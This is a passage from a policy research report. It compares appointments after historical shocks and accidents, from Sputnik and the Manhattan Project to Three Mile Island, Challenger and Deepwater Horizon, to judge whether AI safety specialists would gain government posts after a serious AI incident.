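Killian's appointment looks like the best precedent for AI safety specialists. Sputnik was a frightening technical event that embarrassed the government, and five weeks later Eisenhower had a full-time science adviser reporting directly to him. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, suggests that scientists arguably had a firmer influence on national policy then than at any time before or since. The appointment also seems to have been a change of plan. When a reporter asked Eisenhower a few weeks earlier whether he might name a scientific adviser, he replied "I hadn't thought of that", according to Time's *The Nation Turnabout*.

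Killian, however, had been working for Eisenhower on and off for three years. From September 1954 to February 1955, he directed a secret study of how to prevent a surprise attack. MIT AeroAstro's *How MIT's 10th president shaped the Cold War* reports that his 42 scientists and engineers had unrestricted access to every defence programme and held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations. Eisenhower thought two of their proposals, missile-firing submarines and the U-2 spy plane, too sensitive to spell out in the final report. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Killian attended a council meeting about the study in March 1955. In January 1956 he became the first chairman of the president's board on foreign intelligence, a position the Air Force Historical Foundation lists among his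 government posts.

He returned to the White House on 29 March 1957, six months before Sputnik, with the Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows the group pressing Eisenhower to protect basic research. Killian argued that large industrial firms found basic research to be the best use of their research money.

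The committee met Eisenhower again on 15 October, 11 days after Sputnik. Its chairman was the physicist I. I. Rabi, a friend of Eisenhower's from his time as president of Columbia University. Rabi urged Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser, and Killian added that the adviser should have a supporting committee. Eisenhower agreed with both, and about three weeks later Killian got the post he had helped to design.

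Killian's selection was informal. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986* (1986), he recalled that Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, phoned to invite him to meet several aides, who "looked me over". Adams left the room for half an hour and came back to say that the president had decided to have a science adviser. Eisenhower later offered Killian the job over breakfast. Official records show that the three other aides Killian recalled at that meeting had attended earlier White House meetings with him. The Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) dates the appointment to 3 November, four days before Eisenhower announced it on television, which would make the gap after Sputnik's launch 30 days rather than 34.

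Killian wasn't a specialist either. The MIT historian David Mindell, quoted by MIT AeroAstro, calls him "neither a scientist nor an engineer" but a gifted administrator. His degree was in engineering administration, and he had helped run MIT during the war. By this report's definitions, he was an insider whom specialists trusted. The physicists who knew far more about weapons, such as Rabi and Hans Bethe, got part-time seats on the new President's Science Advisory Committee.

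A specialist eventually got the full-time post in July 1959, 21 months after Sputnik, when the chemist George Kistiakowsky succeeded Killian. Kistiakowsky had worked on the atomic bomb during the war and later on missiles. His appointment fits Haas's theory of how experts rise in government after a shock, but he also had a long record of government work by then.

The post had less power than some people had wanted. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the time that Eisenhower faced demands for a cabinet-level secretary of scientific research with the power to make decisions, but he created an advisory post instead. Newspapers still called Killian a czar, which Killian later said "wasn't the idea at all". According to Time, Eisenhower planned to be his own missile czar, with Killian advising him.

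Advice with direct access could still change policy, though. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Killian describes how this happened with a ban on nuclear tests:

1. The science committee spent a week in Puerto Rico debating whether to support Eisenhower's plan for talks with the Soviet Union. It took the only vote Killian could remember, and one member voted no.
2. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States was facing growing criticism abroad over radioactive fallout.
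3. Killian, who attended the council but wasn't a member, stood up and said that there might be ways to detect Soviet tests.
4. Eisenhower proposed a conference of technical experts to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. James Fisk, a member of Killian's committee, led the American side.

The experts agreed on a detection system, but the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues attacked it. Killian blamed them for the failure of the negotiations that followed. He was describing his own success almost 30 years later, so he may have overstated his part in it, but the official records confirm his regular access to the president.

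Eisenhower also had reason to want an independent adviser. Killian said almost all of the president's scientific advice had come through Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who kept sceptical scientists away from him. Kistiakowsky thought scientists appealed to Eisenhower partly because they "seemed less tainted by particular interests". A president who suspected that AI companies or intelligence agencies were filtering what he heard might want a specialist for the same reason, but only if the specialist seemed independent.

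When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower already had a proposal for a science adviser and a committee of scientists he knew. A document in the Ford Library traces the proposal to 1950, when some scientists and the Pentagon's research board opposed it. President Harry Truman set up the Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never asked for its advice, and Rigden says its members nearly resigned together. This history supports the case for preparing before a crisis, but the scientists had to wait seven years and also needed a more sympathetic president.

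### Plans and relationships

Bush also had a proposal ready and access to the president through Hopkins, who arranged a meeting with Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, as France was collapsing. Bush brought one page describing a committee of scientists that would fund military research itself, and Roosevelt approved it in less than 15 minutes. The administration briefly revived a dormant First World War council to give the committee legal authority. This let Bush, who later called the whole manoeuvre "an end run", spend emergency funds without waiting for Congress.

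Party loyalty seems to have mattered very little. Bush was a Republican who disliked the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reform. This is some evidence against a simple reading of Lewis's theory of loyalty and competence. Perhaps agreement on the immediate task was enough, since Bush wanted to build weapons for a war that Roosevelt expected.

Bush's committee also avoided most of the hiring problem by signing contracts with universities and companies, which let scientists work for the government without becoming officials. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, opened within five months with about 30 physicists. A government that urgently needed AI safety researchers could use similar contracts. This would be faster than hiring them, but it would give them money and access to information rather than a senior post.

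Leo Szilard, the physicist who had done most to raise the alarm about atomic weapons, gained less authority. He helped write the letter that Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, the parent agency of CAISI). For security reasons, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee directing the uranium work when he took it over in 1940. This excluded Szilard and Enrico Fermi, although they continued their experiments under a government contract.

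Bush chose Ridge almost entirely because of their relationship. Ridge had fought in Vietnam and served in Congress, but he wasn't a terrorism expert. He and Bush knew each other from their years as Republican governors, and Bush had considered him for vice president. The president could create the White House job on his own authority, which helps explain why he named Ridge only nine days after the attacks. It also explains why Ridge could coordinate agencies but couldn't command them. Congress later created a new department, and Ridge became its secretary in January 2003, 500 days after the attacks.

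Richard Clarke, the White House official who coordinated counterterrorism and had repeatedly warned about al-Qaeda, would have been a natural choice for the post. He moved to a cybersecurity role that October, but he had asked for the move before the attacks, so it isn't evidence that Bush rejected him for being a specialist.

Kashkari was 35 when he took charge of the bank rescue. He and Paulson had both worked at Goldman Sachs, and both had joined the Treasury in the same year. The law of 3 October 2008 that created his post required Senate confirmation for a permanent holder but allowed the Treasury secretary to name an acting one. Paulson named Kashkari three days later. Acting appointments fill decision-making posts quickly, and they favour people who already work in the department.

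The first permanent holder was Herbert Allison, a former president of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Timothy Massad, a corporate lawyer, succeeded him. In this case, the government brought in more people from industry and law in the months after the emergency, but no outside critics of the banks.

### The vaccine appointments

Slaoui fits the pattern least well. He had a doctorate in molecular biology and immunology and had spent 30 years at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, where he had run the vaccines business. He had never held government office and had no known earlier relationship with Trump. If a specialist is someone who has worked mainly on the problem at hand, Slaoui is a better precedent than Killian.

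However, his expertise was more in making vaccines, which governments wanted, than in the danger itself. His closest equivalent in AI might be an executive who could deliver a working defence against rogue agents, rather than a researcher who had spent years studying why agents go wrong.

In April 2020, less than a month before Slaoui's appointment, the health department removed Rick Bright, an immunologist who had specialised in preparing for pandemics. He ran the federal agency that funds vaccines and drugs for health emergencies. Bright said the department was retaliating because he had resisted the promotion of an unproven drug, but the department denied this. In November he joined President-elect Joe Biden's COVID-19 advisory board. The technical need hadn't changed in those seven months, but the incoming president trusted different people.

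Slaoui's main obstacle was his investments. He was on the board of Moderna, which was developing a COVID-19 vaccine, and owned about $10 million of GSK shares. A federal employee generally can't work on matters that affect his own finances, so he would normally have had to sell the GSK shares or stay out of decisions about GSK. He left Moderna's board and sold his Moderna shares, but refused to sell those in GSK, which he described as his retirement savings.

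The health department therefore hired him as a contractor for one dollar, which exempted him from the conflict-of-interest law for employees and from having to disclose his finances publicly. He agreed to give any increase in the value of his GSK shares to the National Institutes of Health. This removed some of his incentive to favour the company, but he could still benefit from a decision that kept the shares from falling. The conflict became a practical one when Operation Warp Speed agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine that GSK was developing with the French company Sanofi. Democratic politicians and ethics groups objected to the arrangement.

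Contractor status also limited Slaoui's authority. Contractors can't make decisions that the law reserves for officials, so he was formally the chief adviser, although the press usually called him the programme's head. Officials signed the contracts, and an Army general, Gustave Perna, was chief operating officer. A government could bring in an AI researcher who owned shares in an AI company the same way. This would be easier to defend if the researcher gave technical advice than if they decided which companies could release a model.

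Bingham is less clearly a specialist. She had a degree in biochemistry and had spent decades investing in biotechnology, but vaccines weren't her main field. She was married to a Treasury minister, and Johnson appointed her without an open competition. She agreed to work unpaid for about six months, and the temporary terms made it easier to accept the job without giving up her career.

Two other British appointments that May went to people with much less relevant expertise. Dido Harding, a Conservative member of the House of Lords who had run the telecommunications company TalkTalk, became head of the national testing and contact-tracing service. She already chaired a health service body, but her career had been in business. Tom Hurd, a senior counterterrorism official, became the first head of the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which the government set up to monitor outbreaks, but he left the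 following month.

Public health specialists already held the main advisory posts, including chief medical officer for England and chief scientific adviser. When the government needed people to run new operations, it chose them from business and national security. The same could easily happen with AI. A government might listen to the scientists at its AI institute every day and still ask an intelligence official to run the response.

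### When Truman ignored the scientists

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. This surprised American civilian and military leaders, but Rigden says scientists had repeatedly predicted it would happen within five years of the first American test in 1945. The government already had specialists on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the American bomb, and its members included Rabi and Fermi. They had expertise, fame, clearances and seats in government, so a shock that matched their predictions should have increased their influence.

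According to Rigden, Truman didn't consult them. Strauss, a financier then serving on the Atomic Energy Commission, got the committee to meet. It advised strongly against developing the hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. He had asked three officials, all lawyers, to advise him on the decision: the secretary of state, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the commission.

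Truman's dislike of Oppenheimer was part of the reason. In October 1945, Oppenheimer had told Truman that he felt guilty about the bomb, and Truman afterwards said he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again. The scientists were also divided. Teller and some others wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so Truman could find experts who supported what he was already inclined to do.

Rigden sides with the scientists, and his account may make Truman look more dismissive than he was. The committee's advice did reach the president through the commission, so he arguably overruled the specialists rather than ignored them. But the result for appointments was the same, since the shock gave the specialists no new authority and their objections may have made some of them less welcome.

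Under Eisenhower, the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in June 1954. Killian's panels began work that September with full access to secret programmes. A few years after allowing the most famous scientist to lose his clearance, Eisenhower gave scientists their best access to the White House. When Killian arrived in Washington as science adviser, Strauss invited him to lunch and asked him not to reopen Oppenheimer's case.

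The dispute over Oppenheimer's clearance also accelerated a decline in scientists' influence that had begun in the late 1940s, according to a LexisNexis introduction to the science committee's records. Scientists were fighting among themselves and dividing their advice among too many government committees. AI safety specialists are divided too, so a president who wanted to disregard some of them could easily find others to quote.

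### The experts who didn't get the call

The tables at the start of this section list only people who got posts, so we can't calculate from them how likely a specialist is to get one. That also depends on how many specialists were available but not appointed, and history books seldom mention them. If two specialists got posts, the chance was one in six if ten others were available, but about one in 500 if a thousand were.

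A better method is to take a list of experts from before an emergency and see what happened to all of them. Two lists in Rigden's article allow a rough version of this.

**The General Advisory Committee.** The committee had nine members when it was formed in 1946. None of them seems to have gained a deciding or technical post as a result of the Soviet test. At least two, Rabi and Lee DuBridge, later joined the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman ignored. The chemist Glenn Seaborg became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, but not until 1961. He had missed the committee's meeting on the hydrogen bomb, but had written beforehand that he couldn't conclude that the United States should not build it.

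Fourteen scientists, administrators and officials attended the meeting of 15 October 1957, not counting Eisenhower's two aides. One of them, Killian, got the new full-time post within five weeks. Several others served on the new advisory committee, and Jerome Wiesner became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Even in this case, the most favorable to scientists, the immediate gain was one full-time post for an administrator and part-time committee seats for the specialists.

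Both lists contain only people whom the government had already recognised. Szilard wasn't on either, and neither were the many scientists with no official role. Most AI safety specialists today are closer to that last group than to Rabi or Killian, so their chances of a quick appointment are probably lower than the lists suggest.

Looking for experts who were wrongly ignored creates the opposite problem, because people usually identify them after the disaster. Brooksley Born, who chaired the US regulator of futures markets in the 1990s, called for oversight of the derivatives that later contributed to the financial crisis. After the crisis, she got a seat on the commission that investigated it, an advisory post. She looks like a more obvious choice for a powerful post now than she did in 2008, when officials could choose among many economists and regulators who had warned about different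 things. Most of those warnings are now forgotten, and histories also leave out officials who correctly ignored false alarms.

The selection problem also affects which emergencies people study. Bush, Slaoui and Bingham ran programmes that produced famous successes, so their appointments look like good models. A similar appointment that produced nothing would attract less attention. When a government gives more work to someone who already holds the right post, there may be no appointment to count. Anthony Fauci had directed the US institute for infectious diseases since 1984 and joined the White House coronavirus task force in January 2020 without changing jobs. Vice President Mike Pence took over leadership of the task force the following month.

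## Who took charge after technological accidents

After an industrial accident, the people who understand the technology best are often those who built, operated or licensed it, so a government may need their help while it is investigating them. Officials would be in much the same position after a serious AI incident. Wars are a less close comparison because the experts a government needs may not be blamed for the crisis, as American physicists were not blamed for the fall of France in 1940.

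This section looks at four American cases. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill.

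After three of these accidents, the president appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong. Seats on such a commission are advisory posts. The president or his officials also had to choose someone to run the regulator or the programme that had failed, and that job is usually a deciding post.

| Accident | Who led the investigation | Days after | Who then ran the regulator or programme | Days after |
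|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | John Kemeny, mathematician and college president | 14 | John Ahearne, a sitting member of the regulator | 254 |
| | | | Nunzio Palladino, nuclear engineer | 826 |
| Challenger | William Rogers, lawyer and former secretary of state | 6 | Richard Truly, former astronaut and rear admiral (shuttle programme) | 23 |
| | | | James Fletcher, former head of NASA (whole agency) | 104 |
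| Morris worm | No presidential commission | – | No new senior post | – |
| Deepwater Horizon | Bob Graham, former senator, and William Reilly, former environmental regulator | 32 | Michael Bromwich, lawyer and former prosecutor | 56 |

None of the commissioners went on to run the body they had investigated.

Presidents may choose outsiders after an accident because they stop trusting the field's own experts. If so, they would likely keep those experts off the commission and out of the regulator. Or presidents may choose outsiders because they need the public to believe the findings. They would then likely pick neutral or famous people for the commission, but could still go back to the experts for jobs that get less attention.

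### Who sat on the commissions

All three commissions published who their members were, so the members can be counted by profession. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, printed full biographies.

| Main occupation | Three Mile Island | Challenger | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, engineers, pilots and executives from the field concerned | 2 | 8 | 0 |
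| Other scientists, engineers and doctors | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lawyers and politicians | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaders of conservation groups and unions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Journalists and local residents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 7 |

Some people could go in more than one row. Russell Peterson of the Kemeny Commission was president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, but also a chemist and a former governor of Delaware. The top row is less ambiguous. The commission's two nuclear specialists were Thomas Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, and Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had worked on weapons and reactors.

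The membership of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident is hard to explain as distrust of the whole aerospace field. Its chairman, William Rogers, was an outsider, a practising lawyer who had been Nixon's secretary of state and Eisenhower's attorney general. But the vice chairman was Neil Armstrong, and the other members included the astronaut Sally Ride, the test pilot Chuck Yeager, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna and executives from the aircraft and satellite industries. Most of them came from outside NASA, although Ride still worked there.

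Carter's order creating the Kemeny Commission similarly barred full-time employees of the executive branch. Both presidents seem to have worried more about an agency investigating itself than about nuclear engineers or pilots in general. The Deepwater Horizon commission went further and had no members from the oil industry, which the industry's supporters criticised.

Experts who were not commissioners still did much of the work. The Kemeny Commission's full-time staff grew to more than 60, and its technical team also had 33 consultants, including several prominent nuclear engineers. The directors of the technical staff came from NASA, which had experience with complicated machinery but no stake in the reactor. Lawyers ran the teams that examined the electricity company and the regulator. After an AI accident, safety specialists might find it fairly easy to get this kind of temporary job,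 which would give them real influence over the account of what happened but no vote on the recommendations.

### A chairman with no opinion on nuclear power

Kemeny was a strong scientist, though not a nuclear engineer. As a young man he had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic weapons laboratory, and then as Albert Einstein's research assistant. He had also co-invented the computer language BASIC, according to the White House notice in The American Presidency Project's *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Appointment* (1979). In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny admitted that he had known "absolutely nothing about how a nuclear power plant worked". On the way to the White House, he and his wife were still trying to work out what the initials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stood for.

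Carter's aides had sounded out Kemeny beforehand, but the final step took less than a day. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Mr. Kemeny Goes to Washington*, the White House called at 9:30 in the morning to ask him to meet the president at four that afternoon. Carter presented him to reporters at 4:30.

The transcript of Carter's *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1979) is good evidence that credibility mattered. Kemeny told reporters that he represented no special interest and had no personal ambition in taking the job. When one of them asked about his earlier views on nuclear power, he replied that he had not spoken out widely and had not prejudged the issue. Few nuclear experts could have given that answer, and an AI safety specialist with a long public record of warnings couldn't give it either.

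The other members added credibility through their range of views, which Kemeny recalled as running from strongly pro-nuclear to strongly anti-nuclear. They still agreed unanimously on 36 of their 44 recommendations, which made the report hard to dismiss as the work of one side.

The Kemeny commission's members couldn't agree on the most restrictive proposal, a temporary halt to new construction permits. Eight of the 12 voted for at least one of its three versions, but no version got the seven votes it needed (the counts were six, six and four). Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, complained that the commission had written its report to avoid clear answers. A panel with a broad enough membership to convince the public may be unable to agree on drastic recommendations. It also can't enforce the recommendations it makes, as Kemeny acknowledged.

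### Finding someone to run the nuclear regulator

The Kemeny Commission harshly criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had five members and, in Kemeny's view, nobody in charge. It recommended replacing the five members with a single administrator from outside the agency, who could bring in new people. Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, kept the five-member structure but proposed giving the chair more authority and promised to appoint a new chair from outside the agency.

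The chair he was removing, Joseph Hendrie, was a reactor safety specialist with decision-making power. Hendrie was a physicist with more than 20 years in the field and had chaired the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the NRC's *Dr. Joseph M. Hendrie, Commissioner*. He lost the chairmanship despite his expertise because the accident had happened while he was responsible for preventing it.

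There are two accounts of why Hendrie had to go. In a letter from the White House (1979), Carter thanked him and cited the Kemeny Commission's call for outside leadership. After the accident, Hendrie had said publicly that people up to 20 miles away might have to evacuate. Victor Gilinsky, who served on the NRC with him, told Gabriel in *NRC's Hendrie dies* that the governor of Pennsylvania complained to Carter, and that this forced Hendrie out.

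Gilinsky gave this account more than 40 years later, and the official explanation is plausible without it. But if he was right, Hendrie lost the job for giving an honest technical judgement. Environmentalists had also criticised Hendrie since his appointment as too friendly to the industry, so this was not a simple case of politicians silencing a safety advocate. An AI safety specialist running a government testing centre could be in a similar position if a model the centre had tested caused a disaster. The specialist might be the easiest person to replace, even after warning about that exact problem.

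Carter never managed to install the outsider he wanted as chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The temporary chair he appointed was Ahearne, who had already been a commissioner for 16 months and then led the agency for more than a year.

Carter eventually chose Albert Carnesale, a Harvard professor. The American Presidency Project's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nomination of Albert Carnesale To Be a Member* (1980) lists an engineering doctorate, five years in the nuclear division of an aerospace company and a senior job at the US arms control agency. Carnesale had also co-written the study on which Carter based his nuclear energy policy. In *Statement on the Designation of Albert Carnesale as Chairman*, Carter (1980) said he expected Carnesale to be "especially sensitive to the overriding importance of safety". Of everyone considered for a decision-making post after these accidents,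 Carnesale is probably the closest parallel to an outside AI safety specialist whose policy work an administration already likes.

*Reagan Win Blocks NRC Appointment* (Boorstin, 1980) reports that a Senate subcommittee approved Carnesale easily, but Howard Baker and other Republicans blocked the nomination in the full committee from August. Carnesale opposed breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and Baker objected because the government planned to build the first one in his home state of Tennessee. One source told Boorstin that Carnesale's emphasis on safety and his academic background had also put off pro-nuclear senators. Ronald Reagan's victory in the November presidential election effectively ended the nomination.

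An official at the NRC told Boorstin that "any other year he would have sailed through". That may well be true, but Carter had waited until July of an election year, more than 15 months after the accident. If Carter had nominated an outsider in the summer of 1979, senators would have found it harder to reject the nominee. By 1980 the industry's supporters had recovered enough to resist, as Birkland's work on disasters would predict.

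In March 1981 Reagan made Hendrie acting chair, 15 months after Carter had removed him. Palladino took over that July. He had spent 20 years at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and had chaired the same safety committee as Hendrie, according to The American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Nunzio J. Palladino To Be a Member*. He had also served on the Pennsylvania governor's commission on the accident. The press considered him pro-nuclear, the word used in The Christian Science Monitor's *Switching on nuclear power -- safely*. Any distrust of nuclear engineers that the accident had caused at the top of government ended under Reagan.

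### The nuclear navy

The electricity companies responded to Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons among them. INPO's jobs are outside government, but the companies' choice of leader is still informative because they could have chosen almost any nuclear engineer in the country.

They chose Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral. The American Nuclear Society's *Honoring Dennis Wilkinson on the 106th anniversary of his birth* describes how he commanded Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and worked closely with Hyman Rickover, who created the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Wilkinson had been retired for about six years. He was "persuaded" to take the job at 61, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Remembering the 100th Birthday of Vice Admiral Wilkinson*. The companies kept control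 through INPO's board, which was made up of their own executives.

A later head of INPO told the Naval Submarine League that by about 1990 the institute employed 65 veterans of Rickover's programme, more than 20 of whom had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser. Another admiral, Robert Willard, later became INPO's chief executive.

The same thing happened at the regulator, the NRC. Its chair, Palladino, had led the design of the Nautilus reactor core while at Westinghouse. Lando Zech, a retired vice admiral who had once commanded the submarine, succeeded him in 1986. The American Presidency Project's *Designation of Kenneth M. Carr as Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989) shows that the next chair, Carr, was a third retired vice admiral, who had commanded the Atlantic Fleet's submarines. Zech and Carr had both served as ordinary commissioners before becoming chair.

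The Kemeny Commission's diagnosis helps explain these choices. It concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that the main problems were with people. Operators were poorly trained, procedures were confusing and managers didn't pass on warnings. If so, someone who has trained crews to run reactors without accidents is an obvious candidate. Naval officers had worked with the same technology as the civilian industry, but in an organisation with a much better reputation for safety.

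A similar diagnosis of an AI accident could hurt AI safety specialists' chances of appointment. Suppose investigators decide that the model behaved about as well as anyone could expect, but that the company gave it too much access and ignored alarms. Officials might look for somebody who had run a dangerous operation safely, and few AI safety researchers have done that. A finding that nobody understood why the model acted as it did would help the researchers more.

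### What Richard Feynman could change

Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, is the most famous example of an independent scientist on an official investigation. He got onto the Challenger commission partly because NASA's acting head, William Graham, was a former student of his. Feynman hadn't worked on the shuttle, had no career in government to protect, and was ill with cancer.

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The morning of the launch was unusually cold, and cold rubber springs back more slowly, which can let hot gas escape. At a televised hearing two weeks after the accident, Feynman clamped a piece of the rubber, put it in a glass of iced water, and showed that it stayed compressed for a moment after he released it. His demonstration made the failure clearer to the public than the official testimony did.

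Feynman had help finding the O-ring problem. Kutyna later said that Ride had quietly given him test results on the effect of cold, and that he had then steered Feynman towards the subject without revealing his source. Feynman could raise the problem in public without risking a job at NASA, as Ride would have. Independent AI researchers on a commission might similarly be able to raise the concerns of worried employees at AI companies.

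Feynman's other contribution was an appendix on risk. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while many engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. Feynman argued that the managers' number was fantasy. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. He had to threaten to take his name off the report to get the appendix printed in the form he wanted. He also objected to a closing recommendation that the government and the public keep supporting NASA. The commission kept the passage but called it a concluding thought.

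Feynman had no say over who would run NASA. Richard Truly took charge of the shuttle programme on 20 February, more than three months before the commission reported. He had flown on the shuttle twice and then left to lead the Naval Space Command. Fletcher, who became head of NASA in May, had also led it from 1971 to 1977, and the Nixon administration approved the shuttle during that time. NASA put its new safety office under George Rodney, an engineer from Martin Marietta, which built the shuttle's external fuel tank.

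The investigators did affect who handled the evidence. After learning that engineers had argued against the launch the night before it, Rogers asked NASA to exclude anyone involved in the launch decision from its internal inquiry, which Truly then led. The commission could therefore keep some insiders out of the inquiry, but other insiders replaced them. Truly kept the shuttle job until 1989, after flights had resumed, and then became head of NASA.

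### A physicist and a prosecutor after Deepwater Horizon

The oil spill required a third kind of work, which was judging whether BP's plans for closing the well were safe. The well kept leaking for almost three months, so someone had to do this immediately, whereas investigating the cause and reforming the regulator could wait a few weeks.

The government's drilling regulator had little expertise of this kind and had been relying on the industry. In May, 22 days after the explosion, President Barack Obama's administration sent Energy Secretary Steven Chu to Houston to work with BP's engineers. Chu was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist with no background in oil drilling. He brought a small group of outside scientists and the director of Sandia, one of the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The group also included Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, and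 engineers from MIT and Berkeley.

They are among the clearest examples of surge staff in these cases. They checked BP's calculations, suggested ways to look inside the damaged equipment and helped officials decide whether to keep the well closed after BP capped it in July. Some experts feared that the pressure would force oil out through the surrounding rock, but a government scientist's overnight modelling helped persuade officials that the well was sound.

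The scientists had influence because their leader, Chu, was already in the cabinet. He could take their conclusions straight to the president and BP's senior managers, whereas an outside panel with the same knowledge would have had to send a report. AI safety specialists therefore have reason to value a sympathetic scientist in the cabinet, even one from another field.

One member of the group, the physicist Jonathan Katz, lasted only a few days. The Energy Department dropped him after people drew attention to essays on his website that were unrelated to oil wells, including one that defended homophobia. Officials rushing to appoint someone may skip careful vetting and leave journalists and opponents to find problems afterwards, which they will.

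The Minerals Management Service both collected money from offshore drilling and policed it, and government investigators had already reported that its employees took gifts from oil companies. Its director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, left five weeks after the explosion. In June Obama put the agency under Bromwich, a former federal prosecutor and Justice Department inspector general who had since worked at a law firm advising organisations in trouble. He had no experience of the oil industry.

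Obama's choice of Bromwich makes sense if the main fault was corruption or an agency too close to the companies it supervised. Bromwich knew how to investigate misconduct and reorganise an institution, although an engineer could have better judged whether a blowout preventer worked. The post also didn't need Senate confirmation, which partly explains why Bromwich could start within two months while Carnesale never took office.

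Bromwich split the agency into one bureau to sell leases and another to enforce safety, then left at the end of 2011. James Watson, a Coast Guard rear admiral who had helped direct the spill response, took over the safety bureau, followed by Brian Salerno, a retired Coast Guard vice admiral. Naval officers had also been put in charge of nuclear regulation and shuttle management, so the pattern may reflect a general belief that admirals can impose discipline on a dangerous operation more than anything specific to reactors. Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead his AI task force resembles the choice of Bromwich more than the choice of an admiral.

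The commission's January 2011 report recommended that the drilling industry create its own safety institute, modeled on INPO. The main industry association set one up that year, but critics of the industry doubted it would be independent enough.

### Distrust, credibility or party

The need for credibility explains the choice of commission chairs fairly well. Kemeny had no public position on nuclear power, Rogers was a familiar statesman, and Graham and Reilly came from different parties. It explains less well who ran the agencies afterwards. Reagan reappointed a manager who had led NASA while it designed the shuttle, which would have been an odd choice if public confidence had been his main concern.

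Distrust, mainly of particular organisations, explains some of those later choices. Carter wanted a chair from outside the NRC and nominated a nuclear engineer. The utilities avoided their own executives and hired from the navy. Bromwich is the only person in the table who took over a regulator or programme without having worked on the technology or in an agency responsible for it, and the agency he took over was the one with a history of misconduct.

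Party politics is a serious alternative to both explanations. Carter and Obama, both Democrats, looked outside the agency for a new head, while Reagan, a Republican, chose established figures in both nuclear power and space. Three presidents and three accidents are too few to separate the effect of the type of failure from the effect of the president's preferences. The change from Carnesale to Palladino comes closest to a test, because the president changed while the accident and the post stayed the same. It suggests that the president's preferences mattered a great deal.

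### Rewards for having been right

People had warned about all three of the physical technologies before the accidents. The nuclear case has the best documentation. In 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling water. Three people saw the danger in this or in the same kind of failure:

- An engineer named Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo 13 months before Three Mile Island. It explained that operators could damage the core by making this mistake at full power. The memo got lost between two departments, whose heads remembered a conversation by a coffee machine in opposite ways.
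- An NRC inspector raised the Davis-Besse incident with his superiors for months. He finally got to see two of the five commissioners a week before the accident.
- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, worked out from theory that this type of leak could mislead operators. His warnings reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but nobody acted on them.

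After the accident, the NRC created an office to analyse incidents at operating reactors and made Michelson its first director. Among these cases, this is the best precedent for an AI safety specialist who wants a technical post. Michelson had made a specific prediction in writing, an accident had confirmed it, and the new job was to find more problems of the same kind. He worked for a public utility and had advised the NRC's reactor safety committee, so he wasn't a complete outsider. The agency could also appoint him without Senate confirmation.

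Broader critics of nuclear power did worse. Taylor, who had co-written a 1974 book on how terrorists might steal nuclear material, got a seat on the Kemeny Commission but no job at the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists had been the best-known group questioning reactor safety, but its leaders didn't take over any part of the NRC either.

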